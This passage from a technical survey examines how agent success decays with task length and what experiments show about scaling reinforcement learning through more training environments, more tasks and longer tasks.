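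### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Real tasks seldom divide into steps of equal difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by measuring length in the time a person would need. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays with length in the way a radioactive element decays with time:

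P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the time horizon. METR (2026) warns that this is not the length of time an AI can work independently. In this model, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes a one-day job half the time finishes a two-day job a quarter of the time. An agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as T₅₀, and 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

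The half-life formula fitted the early data fairly well. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model it had tested, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The formula predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, which is within the margin of error.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

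P(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life formula, and with k below 1 the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The value of k hardly changed as models improved over the years. The models got better because their risk of failure fell by the same proportion at every point in a task.

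| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of T₅₀ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five times T₅₀ | 3% | 16% | 28% |

On tasks five times as long as T₅₀, a constant failure rate gives mixed results in about 22% of groups of eight, while k = 0.6 gives them in about 76%. With k = 0.6, long tasks would therefore remain useful for training well past the length implied by qⁿ.

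The risk may fall because tasks of similar length differ in difficulty, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025, rather than because agents repair their mistakes. If some tasks are easy for their length and others are hard, the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential even when each task has a constant failure rate, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones. A developer would then get a mix of successes and failures from the easy long tasks and almost only failures from the hard ones. The data also don't determine the exact curve. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves' estimates of the task length at which agents are 99% reliable differ by a factor of twenty.

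### Cotra's effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, included task length in a forecast of AI progress in 2020, years before large-scale RL on language models. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, knows of no earlier discussion of horizons.

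Three of the report's estimates started from the processing power of the human brain. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about that much compute and worked out how many parameters it would have. She then used scaling laws to calculate how many data points it would have to learn from. To turn data points into training time, she needed the effective horizon length, which is the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse.

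Cotra measured this length in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, which is three or four words for a language model. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, so its effective horizon can be about a second. If a model learns only from the outcome of week-long projects, each data point could take a week. Cotra did not know which kind of training would be necessary, so she made an estimate for each of three ranges:

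| Effective horizon length | Central estimate of training compute, in operations |
|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |

Together these had 65% of the weight in the forecast, and Cotra named the horizon length as the forecast's largest source of uncertainty. The median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

That date now looks late to most forecasters, though horizon length is not the main reason. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the biggest error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Keeping only a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because the very short and very long horizons roughly cancel out.

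The retrospective judges Cotra's horizons by METR's measurements, which are of a different quantity. METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. The two match only if a model has to learn long tasks by attempting them in full, and compute budgets suggest that it does not. Cotra reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Her report's central estimate for training with an effective horizon of 12 hours was 3 × 10³⁴ operations, roughly ten million times a leading training budget in 2026. Algorithms that improve threefold a year for six years account for a factor of only about 700 in that gap.

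The comparison is rough, because Cotra was estimating what it would take to train a brain-sized model with much broader abilities than it takes to pass half of a set of software tasks. But models probably learned much of their skill at long tasks from feedback on short stretches of work, especially in pretraining.

Cotra also argues in the post that very long tasks may not need a very long horizon. Teams routinely divide a month-long project into pieces, although they couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and others could carry out the pieces, and together they could make progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it works even fairly well, developers may not need to train models on year-long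 projects.

### When long tasks need not be so hard

The formula qⁿ can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, fix the success rate at s and solve for the length H that a model can manage:

H = ln s / ln q

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time can complete a 34-step task with 50% success. At the same success rate, 99% accuracy per step allows 69 steps, and 99.5% allows 138. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, yet each roughly doubles the length of the task. The length of tasks that models complete could therefore grow exponentially even while progress on a benchmark of short questions seems to be stalling.

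Pessimists and optimists both assume that a model's errors are independent and that it cannot repair them. Pessimists also assume that step accuracy stays roughly the same as tasks get longer, while optimists assume that it keeps rising towards 100%. Vague instructions could keep accuracy well below 100%, because a model cannot reliably get a step right if the right answer is unclear.

Sinha and colleagues showed in experiments that errors are often not independent. They gave models a list assigning a number to each of many five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right. Even so, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

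To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and bigger models were affected too. This may be because models are trained to predict likely text, and more errors are likely to follow a history full of them. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a test of how many numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The leading models now all reason before they answer, so errors that lead to more errors are probably a smaller obstacle than they were, though adding numbers is far simpler than running a project.

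#### Repairing errors and rewarding progress

If a model with accuracy q per step notices and fixes a fraction r of its mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − r). For example, a model with 99% step accuracy that fixes nine mistakes in ten has an effective accuracy of 99.9%, which raises its success rate on 500-step tasks from 0.7% to 61%. This requires that the model can see and reverse its mistakes. It can do both when a bug fails a unit test, but it may be able to do neither after sending an email to the wrong customer.

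Software that is easy to check fits this pattern. Cotra notes that agents given very precise specifications have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will complete half of such software tasks even when they would take a person years to decades, provided the tasks need little new thinking. But precise specifications also remove ambiguity, so these cases do not show how much of the gain comes from repairing mistakes.

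Developers can also reward partial progress. If a 500-step task has a checkpoint every 100 steps and the score is the number of checkpoints reached in order, about 97% of groups have differing scores at 99% step accuracy, the same as for a 100-step task. At first, most of those differences are only in whether an attempt reaches the first checkpoint, which 63% fail to do, so the model learns the task roughly in order. The method requires a grader that can recognise real progress. A bad one may penalise a sound but unexpected approach, or reward work that passes the checkpoints but doesn't help complete the task. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial scores, but a few bits would still be much more than 0.06.

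#### What theory says about length

RL theorists have found settings where a task's length hardly affects how many attempts are needed to learn it. In the simplest, a table lists every state the environment can be in and every action available there. Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade proved in 2020 that the number of attempts needed here grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, provided the total reward for an attempt stays between zero and one. Every attempt gives information about each state it passes through, so the learner can map the environment and plan a route it has never completed. But a language model's state includes everything it has read and written in the attempt, so it is hardly ever in the same state twice. The theorem also limits only the number of attempts, and each attempt still takes more compute when the task is longer.

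Models might instead learn on short tasks and carry the skill over to longer ones. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove that whether this works can depend on how much a model computes before each action. For some problems, a model with little compute per action can use shortcuts to match the best possible performance on the training tasks, yet fail on infinitely many longer tasks that a model with more compute can solve. They also trained small networks on short puzzles, such as moving a few boxes around a grid, and tested them on longer ones. A network that applied the same block of computation several times before acting generally did better than ordinary networks, including some with up to five times as many parameters. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, and none of the networks were language models, but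 the results are a reason to expect reasoning models to carry skills over to longer tasks better than models that answer at once.

#### Starting with short tasks

A developer can take advantage of any such carry-over by lengthening tasks in stages. In the worked example, the model would train on 100-step tasks, where 97% of groups are mixed, until its step accuracy reached 99.9%. It would then succeed on 61% of 500-step tasks and could learn from those directly. But if long tasks required only step accuracy, developers could train on short tasks alone, and task length would not be a separate input worth scaling.

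There seems to be more to it. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested a small model that solved 83% of single school mathematics problems. When they chained two problems so that the second used the answer to the first, independent errors would have meant 69% success, but the model managed only 35%. They attribute the gap to skills that single problems do not exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results, and write the chance of still being on course after problem j as

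sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is the reliability of the extra skills needed at that length. Training on single problems raises p but need not raise σⱼ, so a model can be nearly perfect on each part and still fail at the whole.

In this model, training only on the longest chains requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. Motwani and colleagues prove that lengthening the chains in stages reduces this to polynomial growth, which is about as good as having a reward for every step. The staged approach works only if training at one length raises success at the next enough that some attempts succeed and others fail. This is easiest to arrange with chained problems, because a program can always add another link. Business and research projects have no ready-made series of shorter versions, so somebody would have to design them.

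## Training experiments that vary the number of environments

Researchers encountered the problem of too few environments in video games, years before they trained language models to act. An agent that practises on a few levels of a game can memorise them, score highly and then fail on a level it has never seen. In 2019 Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI measured this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program can keep generating new levels. Agents that trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels in some games. In 2021 a post on the forum LessWrong proposed searching for scaling laws of generalisation in reinforcement learning, which would relate performance in unseen environments to the environments used in training.

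The levels of a Procgen game differ in layout but share the same rules. An agent built on a language model has to cope with larger changes, such as an application with different commands and data. The most detailed measurements of how much such variety helps come from He and colleagues.

### Three inputs, varied one at a time

He and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, repair software, and complete tasks on websites and apps. In the main experiments, they raised one of three inputs 32-fold in six steps and kept the other two fixed. The inputs were the number of environments (8 to 256), the number of tasks (320 to 10,240), and the number of attempts at each pairing of a task with an environment (1 to 32). The researchers ran every setting three times.

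The total amount of training stayed the same as the number of environments varied. A model with 8 environments trained in each one 32,000 times, while a model with 256 trained in each one 1,000 times. If the model with 256 does better, the improvement cannot come from extra training.

They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks and fitted the usual power law with a floor. For the 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics, the exponents were:

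| Input | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss from doubling the input | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | about 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | about 14 times |
| Attempts per pairing | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |

Suppose a model succeeds 25% of the time and the floor is zero. By these exponents, doubling the environments would raise its success rate to about 35%, doubling the tasks to 31%, and doubling the attempts to 28%.

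More attempts also use more compute, so this comparison overstates their benefit. When He and colleagues gave every run the same number of tokens or operations, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while the exponents for environments and tasks hardly changed. With at least three intermediate rewards for partial progress in each attempt, a given number of attempts had the same effect as 1.4 to 2.1 times as many without them, but the exponents for environments and tasks did not change.

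Environments ranked first, tasks second and attempts last in all 21 combinations of model, domain and RL algorithm that the researchers tried, including runs with a Llama model and an older Qwen model. The exponents varied more, with the one for environments ranging from 0.35 to 0.46, so the researchers claim only that the ordering is general.

### New worlds and new structures

The figure of 0.41 is easy to misread because the environments in the mathematics experiments are all variants of one world, a Python tool server. For example, one variant keeps variables between calls, another discards them, and others block a popular numerical library or cut off output after 200 characters. He and colleagues count two variants as different environments if they differ in the available tools, the layout of the stored data, the effects of actions, or the interface of the checking program. By this rule,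 their generator's 2,048 outputs included only 256 different environments.

So the exponent of 0.41 applies to structural variants. Giving the generator new random seeds, which changed the content but not the structure, had an exponent of 0.07, lower than the exponent for extra attempts.

To find the value of new worlds, they fixed the number of environments at 64 and the amount of compute, and then traded variants for worlds. In software repair, for instance, the model trained either on 64 variants of one code repository or on 8 variants of each of eight. Its tests came from repositories that were never in training, and the tests with apps required at least one unfamiliar app. The website tests used the same sites as training. The success rates were:

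| Domain | 1 world, 64 variants | 2 worlds, 32 variants each | 4 worlds, 16 variants each | 8 worlds, 8 variants each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 18.0% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Apps | 28.1% | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Websites | 24.0% | 28.5% | 31.3% | no test |

Success in software repair rose by eight points even though the total number of environments stayed the same. This is the study's best evidence that world diversity helps, because it doesn't rely on a fitted curve.

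The gains also shrank quickly, from 4.4 points to 2.8 and then 0.9, partly because each doubling of the number of worlds halved the number of variants of each. Allowing for this, He and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures. Doubling the number of worlds would then cut the reducible loss by about 26%, and doubling the variants of each world would cut it by about 18%. The exponent for structures is close to the exponent for tasks, which was between 0.24 and 0.27 in these domains, so most of the advantage of environments over tasks comes from new worlds.

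Mathematics is the exception, with an exponent of 0.41 for structures alone. The researchers suggest that structural variety accounts for the whole effect when a domain has only one world. That may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the result, and mathematics is their only domain of this kind.

The estimate for worlds is based on very few of them. The trade-off experiment used up to eight worlds, and a separate test with software repositories, which gave an exponent of 0.46, used up to eleven. To estimate how much a thousandth repository would help, a developer would have to extend the curve to roughly a hundred times the largest number tested.

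The generator can make at most 384 structures, because it combines four modes of execution, four families of tools, three formats for results and eight kinds of state or error behaviour (4 × 4 × 3 × 8). Someone has to design new features to make more, however much compute is available.

### Why tasks need environments

The three inputs also depend on each other. When He and colleagues varied environments and tasks together, extra tasks brought almost no benefit when there were few environments. Adding a term for this dependence to their formula raised the share of the variation it explained from 93% to 98%. This is plausibly because a model trained in few environments soon learns their commands and responses, and then learns little from additional tasks.

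What counts as an environment matters for replication training, the proposal by Barnett and colleagues to have models rewrite existing programs. If each program counts as a new environment, as each new repository does for He and colleagues, the method could supply thousands of environments. If the environment is the model's usual coding setup, the method mostly adds tasks, and the gains from training might level off early. The experiments with repositories favour the first view, at least up to eleven repositories.

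The best input to spend money on depends on its price as well as its exponent. In these experiments, generating one more structural variant cost $4.10 and generating one more task cost $0.18. The two had similar exponents outside mathematics, so tasks were better value there. New worlds were the best use of money only if each cost less than about $40 in total. He and colleagues think a real repository with working tests plausibly costs more than that.

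### How far synthetic data can stretch

Few developers can collect hundreds of real environments, so most of the growth would have to come from generated ones. To price these, He and colleagues treat a synthetic item as a fraction of a real one:

L = f(D_real + κ·D_synthetic)

Here f is the fitted law for one input and κ is the number of real items that one synthetic item is worth. To find the point at which synthetic data starts to do harm, they also held the total amount of data constant and replaced more and more of it with synthetic items until the success rate fell 5% below the rate with real data alone.

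| Input | Value of a synthetic item (κ) when half the data is synthetic | Synthetic items per real item at the point of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Attempts | 0.34 | 1.4 |

The figures are for one representative method per input, but the other methods they tried ranked in the same order. Their explanation is that reality constrains some kinds of synthetic data more than others. A generated environment is a program, so it breaks visibly if it is wrong. A generated task needs only an answer that a grader can check, so it may drift from the tasks people care about. Attempts that a model produces from its own habits are the least constrained.

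These ratios come only from mathematics, and the problems in the "real" pool were synthetic. The tool servers were also made by a generator. The results therefore compare newer machine-made data with older machine-made data, and they may not apply to, for example, a replica of an accounting program used in place of the original.

### A prediction, and figures that do not match

He and colleagues also used their curves from the smaller models, at up to eight units of compute, to predict how best to divide compute. Under their formula, the best use of ten times as much compute should be about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many attempts per pairing and a model 1.8 times as large.

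They then tested the formula on the 14-billion-parameter model with 32 units. It called for 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts per pairing. The predicted success rate was 51.7%, and the measured rate was 51.3%. With the same compute, spending almost the entire budget on repeated attempts gave 42.9%, and a rule borrowed from pretraining, which split the data budget equally among the three inputs, gave 47.3%.

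The agreement is impressive, but the test covers the whole formula, including the effect of model size, so it is weak evidence about the exponent for environments. Also, the generator could supply only 384 of the 500 environments. For the other 116, the researchers combined existing structures with different worlds, although the fit for mathematics had included just one world.

More seriously, the study's own success rates do not seem to match its exponents. Before the main experiments, He and colleagues ran a calibration with the 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics. With 64, 128, 256 and 512 environments, the model solved 28.1%, 30.4%, 31.2% and 31.5% of the test problems, respectively. Yet they report a slope of 0.37 for the step from 128 to 256 environments, which would have raised the success rate from 30.4% to about 40%, not the measured 31.2%.

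The ordering is also faint in the calibration. Three doublings of the environments added 3.4 percentage points, three doublings of the tasks added 3.3, and three doublings of the attempts, from 4 to 32, added 2.6. Gains from all three inputs were close to levelling off by then, so the differences may be larger at smaller scales. But the main experiments cover much the same range of environments and show no levelling off. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the ordering and the trade-off between worlds and variants are safer to rely on than the exponents, and a forecast based on the exponent of 0.41 could be far too optimistic.

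### Larger collections of tool-use environments

Other groups have used many more environments, though with looser controls. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments, each a database with tools for reading and changing it. Software agents searched the web for data on themes taken from real services and product documents, then wrote and tested the tools. The researchers trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 of these environments and tested them on four parts of three existing benchmarks, covering database work, web search, tool use over several turns and airline customer service.

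The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, and the score rose more slowly after that.

This experiment is a weaker test of variety than it looks. The starting score of 18.4% is Qwen3-8B's score before this training, so the first increase includes any gain from training at all. In describing the experiment, Dong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the number of tasks or the compute constant. If both grew with the number of environments, some of the gain came from more training. Half of the average rise also came from web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%. The other three domains improved too, but by much less than the average suggests.

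In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 environments and found a similar curve with up to 140 of them. They varied the number in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate a stronger model's recorded attempts, rather than in RL. The first 20 environments produced the largest gain, and scores continued to rise after that, but more slowly. The researchers drew the smaller sets of environments from one collection of recordings, so a model trained on fewer environments apparently also saw fewer recordings.

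In their more useful experiment, Song and colleagues ranked the environments by how closely they resembled those in a test of tool use, then trained one model on the more similar half and another on the less similar half. Both scored around 32%, compared with 25% before training and 35% after training on both halves. If the gains had come from practicing on material close to the test, the model trained on the more similar half should have scored clearly higher. Apparently the models learned general habits of tool use, such as looking up a record before changing it, which they could have picked up in almost any of the environments.

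A smaller collection can also do well. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made only 85 environments and 2,575 training examples, and they report better results than earlier projects that often used five times as many environments, though one of those projects, by Song and colleagues, used only a little over twice as many. Synthetic requests tend to spell out every step, so the researchers made theirs more realistic by leaving out what a person would leave out, such as an identifier that the model could look up. Their results show that the number of environments is a poor measure of a collection when the quality of the tasks differs, but 170 environments of the same quality might still work better than 85.

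RLVE, a 2025 project by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, controlled compute more tightly. Its 400 environments are programs that generate puzzles and math problems, check the answers, and adjust the difficulty as the model improves. At equal compute, models that trained on more of these environments did better on environments they had not seen. Training on all 400 raised a strong 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's earlier training instead raised it by 0.5 points and used more than three times as much compute.

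Whether RLVE varied environments depends partly on how "environment" is defined. He et al. class RLVE as a way to generate tasks, because the model mostly reads a problem and writes an answer. On that view, RLVE supports the value of variety in general more than the value of varying the settings in which a model acts.

### When more environments made models worse

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with images and got a different result. They gathered 200 environments in which a model has to look at a picture and act on it, such as mazes, card games, sliding puzzles and graph problems. They kept 30 for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that accepts images, on larger and larger sets of the rest. Every run used 7,680 training examples in total. As the number of environments grew, performance sometimes rose and sometimes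 fell.

When the total number of training examples is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer examples for each, which could explain the result. A model trained on 20 environments gets 384 examples from each, while one trained on 160 gets 48. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 256 examples per environment, so that the total grew with the number of environments. Success in the unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. In 20 environments that every model had trained on, success peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160, despite four times as much data.

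To find out why, they made two versions of the same six environments, one with images and one that described the same scenes in text. For each version, they compared a single model trained on all six environments with separate models trained on one environment each. Mixing the environments lowered the average score only from 70.4% to 69.5% in text, but from 48.4% to 43.2% with images. The rules and goals were the same in both versions, so the images must have made the mixture harder to learn.

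The researchers also compared gradients, the changes that training in each environment would make to a model's weights. Training in one environment helps in another if their gradients point in similar directions, and undoes progress there if they point in opposite directions. The image versions produced more extreme cases of both kinds, including several strong conflicts.

They used this to choose a better set. A language model split recorded attempts into abilities, such as finding a target's position, and gave each environment a profile. A program then added environments one at a time, each time picking the one with the highest value of

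gain = new abilities covered − similarity to the chosen set − conflict with the chosen set

Conflict here is the strongest opposition between the candidate's gradient and that of any environment already chosen. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 core abilities. The scores in unseen environments were:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Environments | Single-turn success | Multi-turn score |
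|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Random choice | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Everything available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Everything, with 5.7 times the data | 170 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| Chosen for abilities and low conflict | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

With the same amount of data, 170 environments were about as good as 30 random ones, and 30 well-chosen ones were better than both. Avoiding conflict accounted for most of the improvement. Without the conflict term in the selection formula, the multi-turn score fell to 6.8, below that of the untrained model. The chosen set also worked better than a random one for InternVL3-8B, a model from another family.

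The success rates in the table are hard to reconcile with the peak of 36.4% for 60 environments, because Zhu and colleagues say they used the same unseen environments throughout. The two experiments probably measured success differently. Comparisons within each experiment are still valid, but success rates should not be compared between them.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how many new skills each added environment requires. In the mathematics experiments of He and colleagues, the problems stayed the same while the tool server changed. The tool-use collections add new databases and functions, but they share the basic skill of calling functions and reading the results. The collection of Zhu and colleagues includes environments as different as Sudoku and poker, which have little in common except that both are presented as images.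 A small model then has to learn many skills at once, and these can interfere with each other.

The experiments also differ in how much practice the model got. In the mathematics experiments, it trained on each of 256 environments 1,000 times, with eight attempts each time. In the larger experiment by Zhu and colleagues, it trained on 256 examples from each environment, with 16 attempts per example. They acknowledge that the model may not have been fully trained on some environments. With more practice, scores might rise as environments are added instead of falling, but too little practice does not easily explain why scores dropped when the number of examples per environment stayed the same.

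Perception probably matters most. Zhu and colleagues examined 200 failures and found that the model often misread the picture or misunderstood how its actions changed the scene. A model that misreads the board seldom wins, so RL gives it little to learn from. Providing written descriptions at first and gradually removing them, while enlarging the puzzles in stages, raised the multi-turn score of the chosen set from 12.2 to 16.8. This is consistent with RLVE, where variety helped small models in text-only environments.

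On this account, variety helps when the model is already competent enough to learn from its attempts and the environments share skills. Otherwise, it can hurt. Converting all 200 image environments to text and repeating the experiment would test this. If success then rose steadily with the number of environments, images would be the main cause of the earlier fall. If success still fell, the skills themselves would conflict, and developers would have to choose environments carefully whatever their format.

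### The distance to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The whole study by He and colleagues took about 61,000 GPU-hours, less than the single RL run that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Within the range they tested, larger models gained slightly more from extra environments. In mathematics the exponent was 0.38 at 4 billion parameters, 0.41 at 8 billion and 0.43 at 14 billion, though the margins of error overlap. A larger model may also have enough capacity for skills that compete in a smaller model, which would reduce the conflicts that Zhu and colleagues found.

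Other differences suggest that the leading models would gain less. In the tool-use experiments, the steepest gains came from the first few dozen or few hundred environments, when the models could barely use the tools. The leading models passed that stage long ago, so the smaller gains from later environments are a better guide to how much they would improve. They have also seen far more code and documentation in pretraining, so they may already know much of what an unfamiliar application would teach a small model.

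The tasks were also short. Attempts averaged three or four steps in the mathematics experiments of He and colleagues and about 18 in software repair, and none could exceed about 16,000 tokens. A model that misunderstands an unfamiliar application may still reach the right answer in a task of a few steps, but the same misunderstanding could ruin a task of several hundred. Training in many environments might therefore help more with long tasks than these exponents imply. However, long attempts also use compute that could otherwise go towards more environments, and none of these experiments varied both task length and the number of environments.

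## Training experiments that vary the length of tasks

The experiments on variety mostly used tasks of a few steps. Other researchers have varied task length instead, by joining existing problems into longer ones or by raising the limit on how many turns a model can take. Some train only on short stretches of work and give the model a way to join them.

### Chains of school problems

Motwani and colleagues built their chained problems from GSM8K, a collection of math word problems for schoolchildren. In one chain, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty then wants a wallet that costs ten times as much. She has half the money and gets $45 from her family, which leaves her $5 short. James then writes five-page letters to two friends twice a week, and the model must calculate how many pages he writes in a year (1,040). The grader checks only this final answer.

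They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for 200 updates on single problems, then for 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five. Three comparison runs used as much compute as all five stages together. Accuracy by length of chain was:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 35% | 20% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 87% | 37% | 21% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
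| All lengths mixed | 83% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 83% | 43% | 20% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| In stages, up to two | 86% | 56% | 29% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| In stages, up to five | 86% | 59% | 36% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

Extra training on single problems hardly helped the model with chains of problems. Training only on chains of five also failed, presumably because the model solved fewer than 4% of them at the start and so had little to learn from. The run with mixed lengths left the model far worse at chains than before training, which is harder to explain. Something probably went wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence against mixing lengths.

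Much of the benefit came early in training. After the stage with chains of two, the model did better on chains of five than the run that spent more compute on single problems. The final stage, which trained on chains of five, raised accuracy at that length only from 9.2% to 9.8%. The model apparently had to practise joining problems, but the practice chains could be shorter than five.

Accuracy on long chains was still low. The model solved 86% of individual problems, so it would have solved 47% of five-problem chains if its errors were independent, but it solved only 10%. On chains longer than any in training, it solved 2% to 4%.

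The training also helped outside school arithmetic. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to 3 of the 30 problems, while ordinary RL on single problems reached 6.9%. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 23% to 47%, while ordinary RL lowered it to 12%. Geometry results got slightly worse.

Long examples are usually scarce, so Motwani and colleagues also tried curricula with more short chains and fewer long ones, keeping the total number of examples the same. They trained at each stage until accuracy stopped rising. Curricula with somewhat more short chains did as well as an even split, but took more training tokens. A developer can therefore use more compute to make up for some missing long examples, though the experiment does not show that long examples can be left out entirely.

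### What each extra step costs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how quickly the cost of training rises with length. Their model, Qwen3-4B, reads a list of facts and rules and decides which of four statements follows from them. A program sets D, the number of steps in the proof. For each D, they counted the updates T that the model needed to get 90% of unseen problems right, and found a power law:

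T ∝ D^γ

With plain if-then rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of training updates needed. With a richer logic that added "and", "or", "not" and "for all", γ was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as many updates. An exponential curve fitted worse than a power law in every setting. This is encouraging, because the formula qⁿ makes successful attempts exponentially rarer as tasks get longer, which could have made the training needed grow exponentially too.

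The number of training updates needed depended heavily on the choice of training problems. In one of the simpler logics, doubling the proof depth multiplied the updates by 2.5 when the researchers raised the depth in stages, by 3.2 when they mixed all depths, and by 5.1 when they used only the deepest problems. Mixing worked here, unlike in the school problems. Compute may rise faster than the number of updates, because deeper proofs probably require longer answers.

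Depth alone did little to improve performance on other tasks. On eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, training at depth 16 with if-then rules raised the average score by 0.5 points, while training at depth 12 with the richest logic raised it by 8.1 points.

### More turns for the same tasks

Agents usually have a limit on turns, where a turn is one action and the environment's response. Raising the limit lets them finish and learn from tasks on which they would previously have run out of turns, though it does not make the tasks themselves longer.

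In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine. Training with a fixed limit of ten turns was unstable and often collapsed into redundant actions, while training with a limit of five was stable but levelled off sooner. Their method, ScalingInter-RL, raises the limit from five to eight to ten turns, with 100 updates between changes. The model trained this way answered 38.3% of questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for ordinary RL and 18.8% before training. The scores are consistent with a test of 400 questions, which would make the advantage over ordinary RL about 17 questions. Schedules with final limits of 9 to 15 turns scored between 36.8% and 39.1%, and higher limits did not clearly improve the score.

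In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns per attempt. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the score for the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30. Higher limits didn't raise the score further, but each update took more compute. In a test of function calling, the score levelled off at a limit of about 20. The benchmarks stop an attempt after 50 turns, which may explain why limits above 50 didn't help, but not why the scores levelled off at 20 or 30. That was probably because 20 or 30 turns were enough to finish most of the tasks the model could do. If so, further gains would require longer tasks.

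They also tested ScalingInter-RL with a final limit of 50 turns. On both benchmarks, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, it scored 1.4 to 5 points higher than the better of two fixed limits, 15 and 50. Their own method, which scored higher still, keeps the limit ten turns above the length that covers 90% of recent successful attempts, so the limit can fall as well as rise.

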